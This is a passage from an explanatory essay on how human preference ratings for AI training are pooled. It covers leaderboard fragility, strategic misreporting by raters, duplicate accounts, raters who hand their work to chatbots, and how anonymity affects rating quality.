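The largest collection of votes was the most fragile, while MT-bench, one of the smallest, was the most robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. The experts can't be the whole explanation, since it was nearly as robust with a language model as the judge. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the gaps between them may be wider. More votes make each score more precise, but they don't widen the gap between two models that people like about equally.

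This kind of fragility is weak evidence of capture. Nobody on Chatbot Arena can delete other people's votes, and the researchers chose which ones to drop after seeing all the data. Dropping 17 of 109,892 NBA games also changed the top-ranked basketball team, though nobody thinks those games were rigged.

The result means that first place can depend on two unusual votes. This matters to a company that advertises its rank, but little to someone choosing between two nearly equal models. The closest equivalent in training is when a developer ranks replies by score and always uses the top one, as in the 501 to 500 example.

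### Raters who misreport on purpose

So far, we have assumed that raters choose the reply they actually prefer. A rater who understands how the developer combines the ratings might get a result closer to what they want by lying. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting a preference, whatever the others do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two recent methods for learning from people with different values are not strategyproof.

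Unlike ordinary pooling, both methods allow for differences between raters. One estimates how much each rater values each feature of a response, adds up the values and picks the policy with the highest total. The paper's example has two raters and two features, which could be detail and warmth. The first rater values only detail and the second only warmth. Reply A has 0.5 of each feature, while Reply B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth.

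| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's true value | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's true value | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Total with honest reports | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| First rater's false report | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Total with the false report | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Reply A wins if both raters are honest. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, reply B wins. The first rater then gains 0.25, and the honest rater loses 0.50.

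One liar can do much more damage when there are more raters. Suppose ten honest raters each give accuracy a weight of 1, and the method accepts weights of up to 10. An eleventh rater falsely claims a weight of 10 on a feature that nobody cares about, because the reply with that feature also contains a little of something the eleventh rater wants. That reply wins with a total score of 9.95, against 9.90 for the honest raters' favourite. The liar gains 0.1, and each honest rater loses 0.99. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that average welfare can fall almost to zero in this way.

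However, the proof depends on the honest raters' preferences being so weak that all ten together barely match the strongest claim one person can make. If each had given accuracy a weight of 2, the lie would have failed. The method is vulnerable because it lets people declare how much they care and has no way of checking.

Making a method strategyproof can greatly reduce the welfare it guarantees. With k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average welfare. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in voting theory. If at least three outcomes can win and the rule doesn't use chance, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, which always picks one particular voter's favourite. Strategyproof rules that use chance can also choose the dictator at random, or sometimes restrict the choice to two fixed options, but neither improves the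 guarantee.

Suppose each of 11 raters has a different favourite reply, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to anyone else, and they all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them. The shared second choice gives an average value of 0.99, while a dictator's favourite gives about 0.09. With 101 raters, the dictator's favourite gives only about 0.01. So in the worst case, keeping raters honest by letting one of them decide loses more average value as the crowd grows.

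Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by adding an assumption and using medians. Their method first fits a separate reward function to each rater's comparisons, with a margin of error around it. For each feature, it then takes the median of the raters' weights instead of the average. Finally, it chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

Taking the median gives raters little reason to exaggerate. If five raters weight warmth at −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the average and the median are both 1. If the last rater claims 100 instead of 3, the average rises to 20.4 but the median stays at 1. That rater could move the median by claiming a weight below 1, but only further from what they want.

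The method adds the assumption that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently. This is doubtful for text, where more detail usually means more length. The method also assumes that a weighted sum of known features describes what each rater wants. Even if these assumptions hold, it is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating a rater's weights can leave that rater with a small incentive to lie.

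That incentive shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons. With d features, k raters and n comparisons from each, the bound on the welfare lost grows in proportion to

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. Adding people reduces the first term but increases the second. To double the number of raters without raising the second term, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in all. Real datasets have tended to go the other way: Community Alignment has more raters than HH but fewer comparisons from each. The formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, so the method may do better in practice.

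Another drawback of using medians is that they can fail to reflect a minority's very strong preferences, though they are close to the average when preferences are spread evenly around the middle. In the earlier college chatbot example, most students would mildly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, but a few badly need to. The median weight on mentioning the grants is therefore slightly negative, no matter how much those few students stand to lose.

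### When raters are decisive

Ordinary pooled ratings may be harder to manipulate than these more elaborate methods. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that, under certain conditions, the problem disappears as raters come to reliably choose whichever response they value more.

They first show that a model trained on pooled votes has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery that picks one of each query's raters at random and follows that person's choice. Voting for the gentle reply can only raise its chance of winning, so someone who prefers it has no reason to vote for the blunt one.

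Raters can now exaggerate only by faking certainty. Suppose a rater who slightly prefers gentle replies would honestly choose them 60% of the time, sometimes picking the blunt one because the two seem so close. By choosing the gentle reply every time, this person raises its share in a pool of ten raters by 4 percentage points. A decisive rater already chooses it every time, so they cannot exaggerate further. Unlike the raters in the previous example, nobody can claim a weight of 10, because each comparison accepts one click and every click counts equally.

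The proof has conditions that developers may not meet:

- A weighted sum of fixed features describes each person's preferences.
- Users ask the same mix of questions as the raters judged.
- The trained model chooses between two replies with the probabilities that its scores imply, so a 60–40 split stays close to 60–40.

The last condition fails when a developer trains with a small β or uses best-of-N sampling. The model then tends to write the reply with the highest Borda score, and even decisive raters can gain by lying. In the earlier example with three replies, the blunt reply won although 60 of the 100 raters preferred the gentle one. If 21 of those 60 falsely ranked the blunt reply below the curt one, its Borda score would fall from 0.70 to 0.595, and the gentle reply would win with 0.60. When the scores are close enough, a single rater can change the winner by lying.

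Strategyproofness also doesn't give people equal influence. In the lottery, a person's chance of being drawn depends on how many ratings they supplied. A WebGPT contractor who supplied 10% of the ratings would in effect decide 10% of the answers, even when rating honestly.

Decisive raters also bring back the problem Gölz and colleagues identified, because raters' clicks don't show how much they care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a lottery among raters can yield an arbitrarily small share of the best achievable welfare. The lottery does worst when a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly want the opposite.

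They looked for this pattern in data on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. The chatbot data came from 2,387 Community Alignment raters. The pattern did not generally appear, and the strategyproof lottery lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare. Some of the Community Alignment raters still did worse under the lottery than if the model had chosen replies at random. Pooled training and a policy that maximised average welfare also left some people worse off than random choice would have.

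### One person with several accounts

A developer can limit one rater's influence by capping how many ratings each account may submit, or by adding the kind of random noise used to protect privacy. Such limits do little if one person can open thirty accounts. Using the median rating has the same weakness, since thirty matching ratings can move it even though one cannot.

In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008), Vincent Conitzer studied voting rules that treat all options alike and under which nobody gains by casting extra votes or does better by staying away than by voting. He proved that every such rule works as follows. With some fixed probability, it ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If all the voters prefer the same one, that option wins. If anyone disagrees, the rule flips a coin between the two.

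Suppose there are only two replies, and 99 people vote for the gentle one while one person votes for the blunt one. That person could tie the count at 99 to 99 by casting 98 more votes, and a rule that treats the replies alike must then give each a 50% chance. For the extra votes not to help that person, the blunt reply must already have at least a 50% chance at 99 to 1.

Now suppose only one person has voted for each reply, so each again has a 50% chance. Another 98 supporters of the gentle reply then vote one at a time. Voting must never hurt them, so the gentle reply's chance cannot fall with any of these votes, and at 99 to 1 it is also at least 50%. Since both replies have at least a 50% chance at 99 to 1, each must have exactly 50%.

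A rule that settles every disagreement by a coin flip is useless for training because it discards nearly everything the raters said. A developer must therefore either accept some risk from extra accounts or make them hard to get. The theorem assumes that extra votes are free and unlimited, and that assumption no longer holds if the developer checks identities or charges for accounts.

When a person can make only a limited number of extra accounts, a bigger honest crowd helps. Overturning a 60 to 40 majority takes 21 extra votes, while overturning 600 to 400 takes 201. But the number of votes needed depends on the margin, so three can overturn a vote of 501 to 499. Leaderboards have close races near the top, and Huang and colleagues cite a study by Min and colleagues finding that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could significantly change Chatbot Arena's top rankings.

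Moving the result takes about one vote in several thousand, and a determined person could plausibly cast that many. Researchers have proposed requiring users to log in, limiting how fast they can vote and searching for suspicious voting patterns. Logging in helps only if the organiser can tell people apart, so users have to give up some anonymity towards the organiser.

### Raters who pass the work to an AI system

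Even when each account belongs to a different person, the ratings may not be independent. If many raters ask the same language model how to rate, their ratings largely repeat that model's output.

Suppose 100 people would choose a gentle reply over a blunt one by 60 to 40, but 30 of them, drawn in proportion from both sides, copy a chatbot's choice instead. The other 70 split 42 to 28. If the chatbot picks the gentle reply, it wins 72 to 28, and its lead in log-odds grows from 0.41 to 0.94. If the chatbot picks the blunt reply, the blunt reply wins 58 to 42. The chatbot's choice therefore determines the winner, even though nobody planned it. The percentages would be the same in a pool of 10,000 if 30% of people did this. Using different chatbots would help only a little if they make similar choices, as Kohli's nine AI judges did.

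The available evidence comes from surveys and other tasks that ask for written answers, so it doesn't show how often this happens when people compare replies. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 people to answer questions about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They looked for signs of AI use in how participants typed, pasted and answered. Suspected use ranged from under 10% on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, to over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, even though all the participants had approval ratings above 98% for their past work.

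These percentages are uncertain because Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used AI. They also counted people who might only have asked a chatbot to tidy up their own answer. An earlier survey they cite found that 34% of participants admitted using a language model, well above Xu and Malkin's figure for Prolific. Preventing people from copying and pasting reduced suspected use on Mechanical Turk, but the answers got worse.

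Researchers who run such studies have noticed the problem. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 of them between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from AI. The proportion was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers may miss some cases. More than half of the 44 excluded the suspect answers, but about one in seven kept them in the data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

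In those cases a person was still involved. Xu and Malkin saw no participants using AI agents that could complete the whole survey for them, but by early 2026 such agents had become cheap to run. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents complete a survey 40 times each. Three ran on the researchers' own computer with no usage fees, and the other six cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. People had earned £0.75 for answering the same questions.

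No single check reliably caught all nine agents. Rilla and colleagues cite estimates that such agents are still rare on most paid platforms, but warn that those estimates may not hold in the future now that the cost has fallen. They tested one survey and did not tune the agents to avoid detection, so more determined users might evade the checks more often.

The agents differed from people much more in their written answers than in their timing or numerical ratings. This makes them harder to detect in preference data, because a click on one of two replies contains no writing to examine. Asking raters to explain some of their choices, as Community Alignment did, would give a developer more to check.

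## How anonymity changes the way people rate

No published experiment appears to test rater anonymity in AI training, so the closest evidence comes from a news website, a laboratory in Zurich, a scientific conference, a study of fact-checking and surveys on sensitive subjects. Some of it concerns what people know about each other, and the rest what the organiser knows about them.

These settings differ from AI training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors, produce preference labels inside managed systems. Voters on a website are unpaid, conference reviewers have professional reputations to protect, and survey respondents describe themselves instead of judging text. The evidence on copying probably applies wherever raters can see each other's choices, but the evidence on effort is harder to apply because a developer can pay raters and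 check their work.

### Seeing other people's votes

The jury theorem and the square-root rule assume independent votes. Suppose 60% of raters privately prefer the gentle reply about the brother's loan, but everyone can see the first rater's choice. Each later rater has a 20% chance of copying that choice and otherwise votes as they prefer. If the first rater picked the gentle reply, 68% of the others do too (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6). If the first rater picked the blunt reply, only 48% of the others pick the gentle one (0.8 × 0.6), so the gentle reply loses.

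The first rater picks the blunt reply 40% of the time, so in a crowd of 10,000 the blunt reply wins on about 40% of such prompts. With independent votes it would almost never win. Two later votes on the same prompt have a correlation of only 0.04, but by the design-effect formula, even an unlimited number of raters would then give no more information than 25 independent ones. Copying at this rate lets the first rater decide many of the results, but it doesn't favour the majority on average. Over many prompts, the gentle reply still gets 60% of the votes.

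*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) measured how much early votes matter on a news site where users vote comments up or down. The researchers cast some votes themselves because, as Aral explained to MIT News, a comment with many early upvotes may simply be good. Over five months they studied 101,281 comments and gave some of them, chosen at random, a false upvote or downvote as soon as they appeared. They left 95,290 alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, so about 6,000 received a false vote.

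In the 2013 *Science* paper on social influence bias, a false upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25% on average. False downvotes had little lasting effect on scores because, Taylor explains, some users copied them while others corrected them, and the two reactions cancelled out.

The false upvotes raised scores at least partly by changing people's opinions. The proportion of upvotes changed within the same groups of users. Taylor reports that the false votes also attracted more voting, but he and his co-authors found little evidence that they attracted different kinds of people, such as those who tend to upvote.

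People can copy an opinion without knowing whose it is. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in isolated cubicles, twelve at a time, and asked them to estimate figures such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's separate estimates or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money for accurate answers and gained nothing by agreeing.

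When students could see other people's estimates, their own estimates became more similar, but the group's combined error did not fall significantly. The estimates also shifted so that the true answer lay closer to the edge of their range, and the students became more confident.

An identity that holds for any set of estimates explains how people can agree more without the group doing better:

average individual error = collective error + diversity

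(1/n) Σ (truth − xᵢ)² = (truth − x̄)² + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is one person's estimate, x̄ is the average, and n is the number of people. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 70, 90 and 110. The average is 90, so the collective error is 10² = 100, and the average individual error is about 367. If everyone then moves halfway towards the average, the guesses become 80, 90 and 100. The average individual error falls to about 167, but the average guess is still 90. A developer who judged ratings by how well raters agreed would think the ratings had improved.

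The groups' combined error did fall slightly in the Zurich experiment, especially when students saw the average. Most had guessed too low, but a few very high guesses pulled up the average, so following it happened to bring them nearer the truth. Later work also suggests that influence can help. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the outcome depends on how far influence is concentrated in a few people and on how the first estimates are spread. In the mathematical model in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy determine whether influence helps or harms.

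A question of taste, such as how gently to refuse a brother, may have no correct answer for a group to move towards. Lorenz and colleagues expected people to copy each other even more on such questions, but tested only factual ones.

Experts don't always react to other people's ratings in the same way. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Teplitskiy and colleagues showed reviewers fake scores attributed to other reviewers. The reviewers changed their own scores 47% of the time. They lowered 64% of initially high scores but raised only 24% of initially low ones. On the news site, by contrast, it was the upvotes that had a lasting effect. In another trial, Stelmakh and colleagues found no sign that conference reviewers follow whoever speaks first.

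### Hiding names when opinions are visible

Rastogi and colleagues ran their own trial at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) to test whether seeing names matters when people can already read each other's opinions. Reviewers first wrote separate reviews of a paper and then discussed it online. The researchers randomly divided 701 papers and 581 reviewers into two groups. Only one group could see who else was reviewing the same paper. All reviewers could read the other reviews of their paper, and the meta-reviewers, who oversaw the discussions, knew the reviewers' names in both groups.

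The researchers then looked at papers that had both senior reviewers, such as professors, and junior ones, such as doctoral students. For each paper, they checked whose original score was closest to the final decision.

| | Names hidden | Names visible |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to a senior reviewer | 40% | 50% |
| Closest to a junior reviewer | 29% | 25% |
| Tie between the two | 31% | 25% |

If hiding names had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues also tested several other outcomes, which makes one such result less surprising. They call the senior reviewers' extra influence undue, but they did not measure whether the decisions were right, and that influence may sometimes be justified. The trial may also understate the effect of names, because the meta-reviewers could still defer to people they recognised.

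Hiding names did no obvious harm to the discussion. Anonymous reviewers posted slightly more, with 0.53 posts per reviewer per paper compared with 0.46 when names were shown. Nearly all the increase came from senior reviewers, although people often argue that anonymity helps junior colleagues speak up. A language model scored the posts as equally polite in both groups. Reviewers in both groups also reported similar experiences in a survey, but fewer than a quarter responded.

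Visible names can also make it easier to put pressure on raters. Of 167 people who answered a question about this, 12 reported dishonest behaviour that they linked to visible names, usually at another conference. In some cases, the paper's authors had learned a reviewer's name and pressed for a favourable review. But one respondent thought that a dishonest reviewer could steer an anonymous discussion more easily.

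Knowing someone's political party can influence people even when they don't know that person's name. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) studied notes that add context to misleading political posts on social media. In summer 2023 they recruited 432 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each person wrote a note alone, then revised it in an online chat with a partner. Only some pairs knew each other's party.

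Experts generally rated the joint notes more helpful than the individual ones, but the improvement was smaller when partners knew each other's party. Some of those pairs wrote slightly worse notes together than alone. Democrats and Republicans who rated the notes separately saw the same decline. Pairs with one member from each party wrote better notes on Republican posts than pairs of Republicans did, but the mix of parties made no difference on Democratic posts.

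This experiment varied what the people writing notes knew, not what the people rating the notes knew. It is therefore most relevant to developers who ask raters to discuss a case and agree on an answer, and less relevant to those who ask each rater to work alone and choose between two replies.

The four experiments changed different things:

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What stayed the same |
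|---|---|---|
| Muchnik, Aral and Taylor | The first vote on a comment | How the site displayed votes |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Whether people saw others' estimates | Nobody knew whose estimates they were |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Whether reviewers saw each other's names | Everyone could read the other reviews |
| Juncosa and colleagues | Whether partners saw each other's party | Partners wrote a joint note |

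Hiding names doesn't stop people from copying visible votes, as the students in cubicles showed. Raters can't copy votes they can't see, even if they know who the other raters are. A rater who judges a pair of replies without seeing anyone else's choices already has this protection. Developers remove it if they show a running total of votes or let raters discuss an item before judging it.

### Candour and carelessness

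Whether the developer can identify raters may affect whether they say what they really think. A contractor who believes the developer wants warm replies may choose them to keep the job, even when a blunt one seems better. If the developer can't tell who made the choice, the contractor has less reason to pretend, but also less reason to read both replies, since nobody can trace a careless choice.

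In *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*, Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) report experiments in which complete anonymity led college students to admit to more socially undesirable attitudes and behaviour but made their answers less accurate. Lelkes and colleagues argue that extra admissions do not prove greater honesty, although researchers had often treated them as proof.

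Anonymity can lead more people to admit something while making their answers less accurate overall. Suppose 20% of students have cheated in an exam. When they sign their names, half of those who cheated deny it, so 10% of all students admit cheating and 10% give a false answer. When they answer anonymously, nobody lies, but 30% of students tick yes or no at random. Admissions rise to 29% (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50%), and half of the random answers are wrong, so 15% of all answers are false. A researcher who looked only at admissions would conclude that anonymity had made the students more honest.

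Hiding a preference and clicking at random can distort ratings in opposite directions. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a gentle reply and 40% prefer a blunt one, which gives a reward gap of 0.41 between the two replies. If the company knows the raters' names and a quarter of those who prefer the blunt reply pretend otherwise, the split becomes 70 to 30 and the gap more than doubles, to 0.85. If raters are anonymous and candid but a fifth of them click at random, the split becomes 58 to 42 and the gap shrinks to 0.32. In this example, the anonymous ratings are closer to what people want and don't exaggerate the majority's preference.

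If anonymity makes raters hurry, and hurried raters pick the longer reply because it looks more thorough, anonymity adds a shared bias that a larger crowd can't remove. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent answers in two datasets of human feedback on AI leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

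Ghafouri and colleagues didn't vary anonymity, so their results don't show whether it makes raters less consistent. Raters can also be inconsistent without being lazy. Survey researchers have known for decades that people will answer questions on which they have no real opinion, often forming a preference on the spot from whatever cues are available. Anonymity can encourage people to reveal an opinion only if they already have one.

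Even in anonymous and very private surveys, people underreport being gay, having had same-sex experiences and being hostile towards gay people. Researchers can detect this by giving two groups a list of statements and asking only how many are true of them. Only one group's list includes the sensitive statement, so the difference between the groups' average counts estimates the proportion of people for whom it is true. If that estimate is higher than the proportion who admit to it when asked directly, some people are concealing it despite the promise of anonymity.

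A similar reluctance could affect ratings of chatbot replies about religion, immigration or sex, though its size there is unknown. It probably matters less when raters compare two explanations of a spreadsheet formula. Few paid raters are completely anonymous. Crowdwork platforms attach approval ratings to accounts, so workers have a reputation to lose even if the developer doesn't know their names. The carelessness that Lelkes and colleagues found therefore applies more to open web polls than to paid annotation.

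### Twitter's aliases

Birdwatch, which later became Community Notes on X, was Twitter's programme for having users write notes on misleading tweets and rate each other's notes. When the pilot began in January 2021, contributors took part under their Twitter usernames. On 22 November 2021, the company replaced these with aliases, automatically generated names that the public could not connect to Twitter accounts. New contributors chose an alias from five random options and could not change it later.

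Twitter's *Aliases*, a guide for contributors, says the company wanted aliases to make people feel comfortable taking part, and believed that aliases could reduce bias by keeping attention on what a note says instead of who wrote it. The guide also cites recent research suggesting that aliases might reduce polarisation, because people could cross party lines or criticise their own side without fear of retribution.

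These were the company's own claims, worded as possibilities, and the guide doesn't compare ratings before and after the change. The results from UAI make it plausible that hiding names reduces deference, and those from Juncosa and colleagues make it plausible that hiding party labels helps people work together. But Juncosa and colleagues also note that readers can infer a contributor's politics from the note itself. An alias can therefore leave a contributor's political side obvious, and they cite studies of Community Notes data in which users rated notes from their own side as more helpful.

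The evidence that contributors wanted aliases is more direct, though it too comes from Twitter. According to Social Media Today, the company said that people ranging from its most active contributors to those still thinking of joining "overwhelmingly voiced a preference" for aliases. The preference was strongest among women and Black contributors. If some of them would otherwise not have joined, aliases may have changed who took part as well as how they rated. That could reduce the selection bias that Meng describes, even if nobody rated differently.

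Twitter tried to keep contributors accountable by giving each alias a public profile. The profile showed the notes written under that alias and measures of how helpful other people had found its notes and ratings. Engadget's *Twitter adds aliases to protect contributors to its Birdwatch fact check program* (2021) adds that each note on the profile would show its current rating. Careless writing would therefore damage the alias's record, but not the contributor's own reputation.

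A permanent record also puts privacy at risk. Twitter moved contributors' old notes to their new aliases, so a reader who remembered the username on an old note could work out who was behind the alias. The company said the only complete protection was to delete all earlier contributions and start again.

Meta doesn't show contributors' names on their community notes because it wants people to rate a note on its content and helpfulness, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. The company says it may later add profiles with a record of past contributions and perhaps a unique display name. Contributors need an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. These requirements make it harder to get extra accounts, but they don't reveal anyone's identity to other users.

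### Choosing what to hide

The best-supported way for a developer to weaken popular pressure is to hide everyone else's votes until a rater has submitted their own. This keeps ratings independent, and nothing in these experiments suggests it would make people careless. The developer can still show the votes afterwards and ask raters to reconsider, as long as it keeps the first answers.

Hiding names and party labels also weakens deference to rank and hostility between groups, but the evidence for this is weaker. It could lower the quality of a discussion if the people who lose influence know the most. Suppose a doctor and nine other raters are discussing a chatbot's medical advice. If nobody knows who the doctor is, the group may outvote the only person who noticed a dangerous dose. The developer could avoid this by collecting ratings separately and recording the doctor's profession without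 showing it to the other raters.

Making raters completely anonymous to the organiser is the arrangement most likely to lower quality, because it removes a reason to be careful as well as a reason to pretend. It may still be worthwhile on subjects where raters fear the organiser's disapproval. A lasting alias with a track record might keep raters more careful than complete anonymity would while allowing some candour, but raters who know that their record is scored may start choosing whatever they expect the organiser to reward.

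## What is lost when ratings carry no rater identifier

A developer can hide raters' names from one another and still keep a pseudonym on every rating. If the developer drops the pseudonym too, some information is lost, and collecting more ratings cannot replace it.

Two populations with different preferences can give the same ratings when comparing two replies, A and B. In one population, everyone is indifferent and picks at random. In the other, half the people always choose A and half always choose B. If each person judges the pair once and the developer stores the answers without identifiers, both populations give 50% for A. A million more answers would make that estimate more precise but would not help the developer tell the two populations apart.

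Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes a group of indifferent people from a group with fixed preferences. Indifferent people repeat their answer half the time, while people with a fixed preference always do. If ten people all repeat their answers, indifference is a poor explanation, because ten indifferent people would all do so only about once in a thousand tries. The developer needs to know which two answers came from the same person, but not who that person is.

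The difference matters for training because the indifferent population will accept either reply, while in the divided one, a model that always writes A gives the same half of its users the reply they like less every time. In that case, it may be worth asking users which kind of reply they want.

### Three populations behind one 60–40 split

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, divide users into types, each with its own reward for every response. They ask whether a developer can train one model to maximise the average of those rewards. They prove that a developer with anonymous data cannot learn even which responses have the higher average, however many comparisons there are, and that this can happen with only two responses and two types of user.

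The invented populations below show why. Each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, so the rater's reward for the gentle reply minus their reward for the blunt one equals the log-odds that they choose the gentle reply.

| Population | Share of votes for the gentle reply | Average reward gap | Same person picks gentle twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses gentle 60% of the time | 60% | 0.41 | 36% |
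| Half choose it 90% of the time, half 30% | 60% | 0.67 | 45% |
| Three-quarters choose it 79.7% of the time, a quarter 1% | 60% | −0.12 | 48% |

In the last population the blunt reply has the higher average reward because a quarter of the raters strongly dislike the gentle one. Anonymous single votes look the same in all three cases, so standard training would learn a gap of 0.41 each time. Gölz and colleagues rely on a similar argument for their limit on distortion. With only one comparison from each unlabelled user, a developer cannot sort raters into groups.

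Only the last column differs in a way the developer could observe, and filling it in requires two answers from one person.

### What paired answers add

Standard training treats the pooled vote as if it came from one typical rater. Shirali and colleagues work out the error this causes. If m is the average reward gap across raters and V is the variance of that gap, the share of votes for the gentle reply is approximately

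σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the Bradley–Terry curve. (A term for each rater's distance from the average drops out, since those distances sum to zero.) Standard training keeps σ(m) and ignores the rest. When m is positive, σ″(m) is negative, so disagreement among raters pulls the vote towards 50–50 and the model learns too small a gap.

Correcting this takes an estimate of V. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous data cannot provide one through any method that minimises a sum of losses over separate records, which covers most practical training. Paired answers can:

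V ≈ ( J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² ) / σ′(m)²

J₁ is the chance that a rater picks the gentle reply both times, and J₂ is the chance that a rater picks the gentle reply first and the blunt one second. Their sum is the share of votes for the gentle reply. The numerator is therefore the variance across raters in their chance of choosing the gentle reply, and dividing by the squared slope of the curve, σ′(m)², converts that variance into units of reward.

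For the population that splits into 90% and 30%, J₁ is 0.45 and the numerator is 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09. Solving for m gives a gap of 0.70, close to the true 0.67 and far from the uncorrected 0.41. For the lopsided population, the correction makes the estimate worse, raising it from 0.41 when the true average is −0.12. This happens because variance measures how widely raters differ but not on which side the extreme ones lie.

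Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of different comparisons that the same person judged, then use it to predict how one person would answer the same comparison twice. Raters therefore don't have to repeat a comparison, and any two ratings under one pseudonym can help if the model predicts well for pairs of comparisons outside its training data.

In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise in the middle, while the best policy favoured responses on either side of it. Corrected DPO shifted to these better responses when the correction was at the strength the theory recommends, and shifted further when the researchers increased that strength.

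A developer who knows each rater's type, and gets an answer from every type on every comparison, can recover the average gap exactly by using only the comparisons on which all types agree. When half the raters pick the gentle reply 90% of the time and the other half pick it 30% of the time, a pair with one rater from each half agrees on the gentle reply with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and on the blunt one with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The log of 0.27/0.07 is 1.35, and half of that is the true average gap of 0.67.

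This method discards the two-thirds of comparisons on which the raters disagree. With ten types who each choose the gentle reply 60% of the time, all ten agree on only about 0.6% of comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method of this kind that trains the policy directly and finds the right answer must waste data in this way. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which uses all the data but takes more computing and storage.

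The researchers tested the agreement-only method on Llama-3-8B, using HH prompts and three simulated types of user who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% when trained on anonymous data. For a policy trained directly, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. They kept drawing simulated answers for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't count the extra labels the method needs. Real users would also have to reveal their type somehow, perhaps through a questionnaire.

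### People who would rather choose neither

A 50–50 split can also come from people who have no preference but face a form with only two buttons. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe each comparison with three numbers:

- μ, the average leaning, is the share of votes for A minus the share for B.
- τ, the lasting disagreement, is the variance of raters' own leanings. It is 0 if everyone leans the same way to the same degree, and 1 if half always choose A and half always choose B.
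- α is the share of answers that would have been "neither" if the form had allowed it.

They assume that someone with no preference clicks at random when forced to choose. Anonymous forced choices then determine μ and leave the other two numbers almost free. The only limits are

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

For a 60–40 split, μ is 0.2. Up to 80% of the answers could come from people with no preference, and τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96.

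A developer can find τ by taking the rate at which two different people disagree, subtracting the rate at which one person contradicts an earlier answer, and doubling the result. If 60% of people always choose the gentle reply and 40% always choose the blunt one, two different people disagree 48% of the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so τ is 0.96. If each person instead chooses at random, picking the gentle reply 60% of the time, both rates are 48% and τ is 0.

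Asking raters the same question more than once doesn't distinguish those who waver from those who have no preference, since both contradict themselves. Letting them abstain separates the two groups, but it doesn't measure lasting disagreement.

| What the developer collects | Average leaning (μ) | Lasting disagreement (τ) | No preference (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forced choice per anonymous rater | Yes | No | No |
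| Forced choices, some repeated by the same person | Yes | Yes | No |
| One answer per rater, with "neither" allowed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repeated answers, and answers with "neither" allowed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer would respond differently to each of these numbers. Wavering is noise to average away, lasting disagreement is a reason to personalise, and a high α suggests that the model should ask a follow-up question. In simulations with matching 512-vote samples, a rule that used only the anonymous votes chose among these responses little better than chance. Saravanan and colleagues recovered all three numbers reliably only when they added both repeated pairs and answers with an abstention option, using up to 64 of each.

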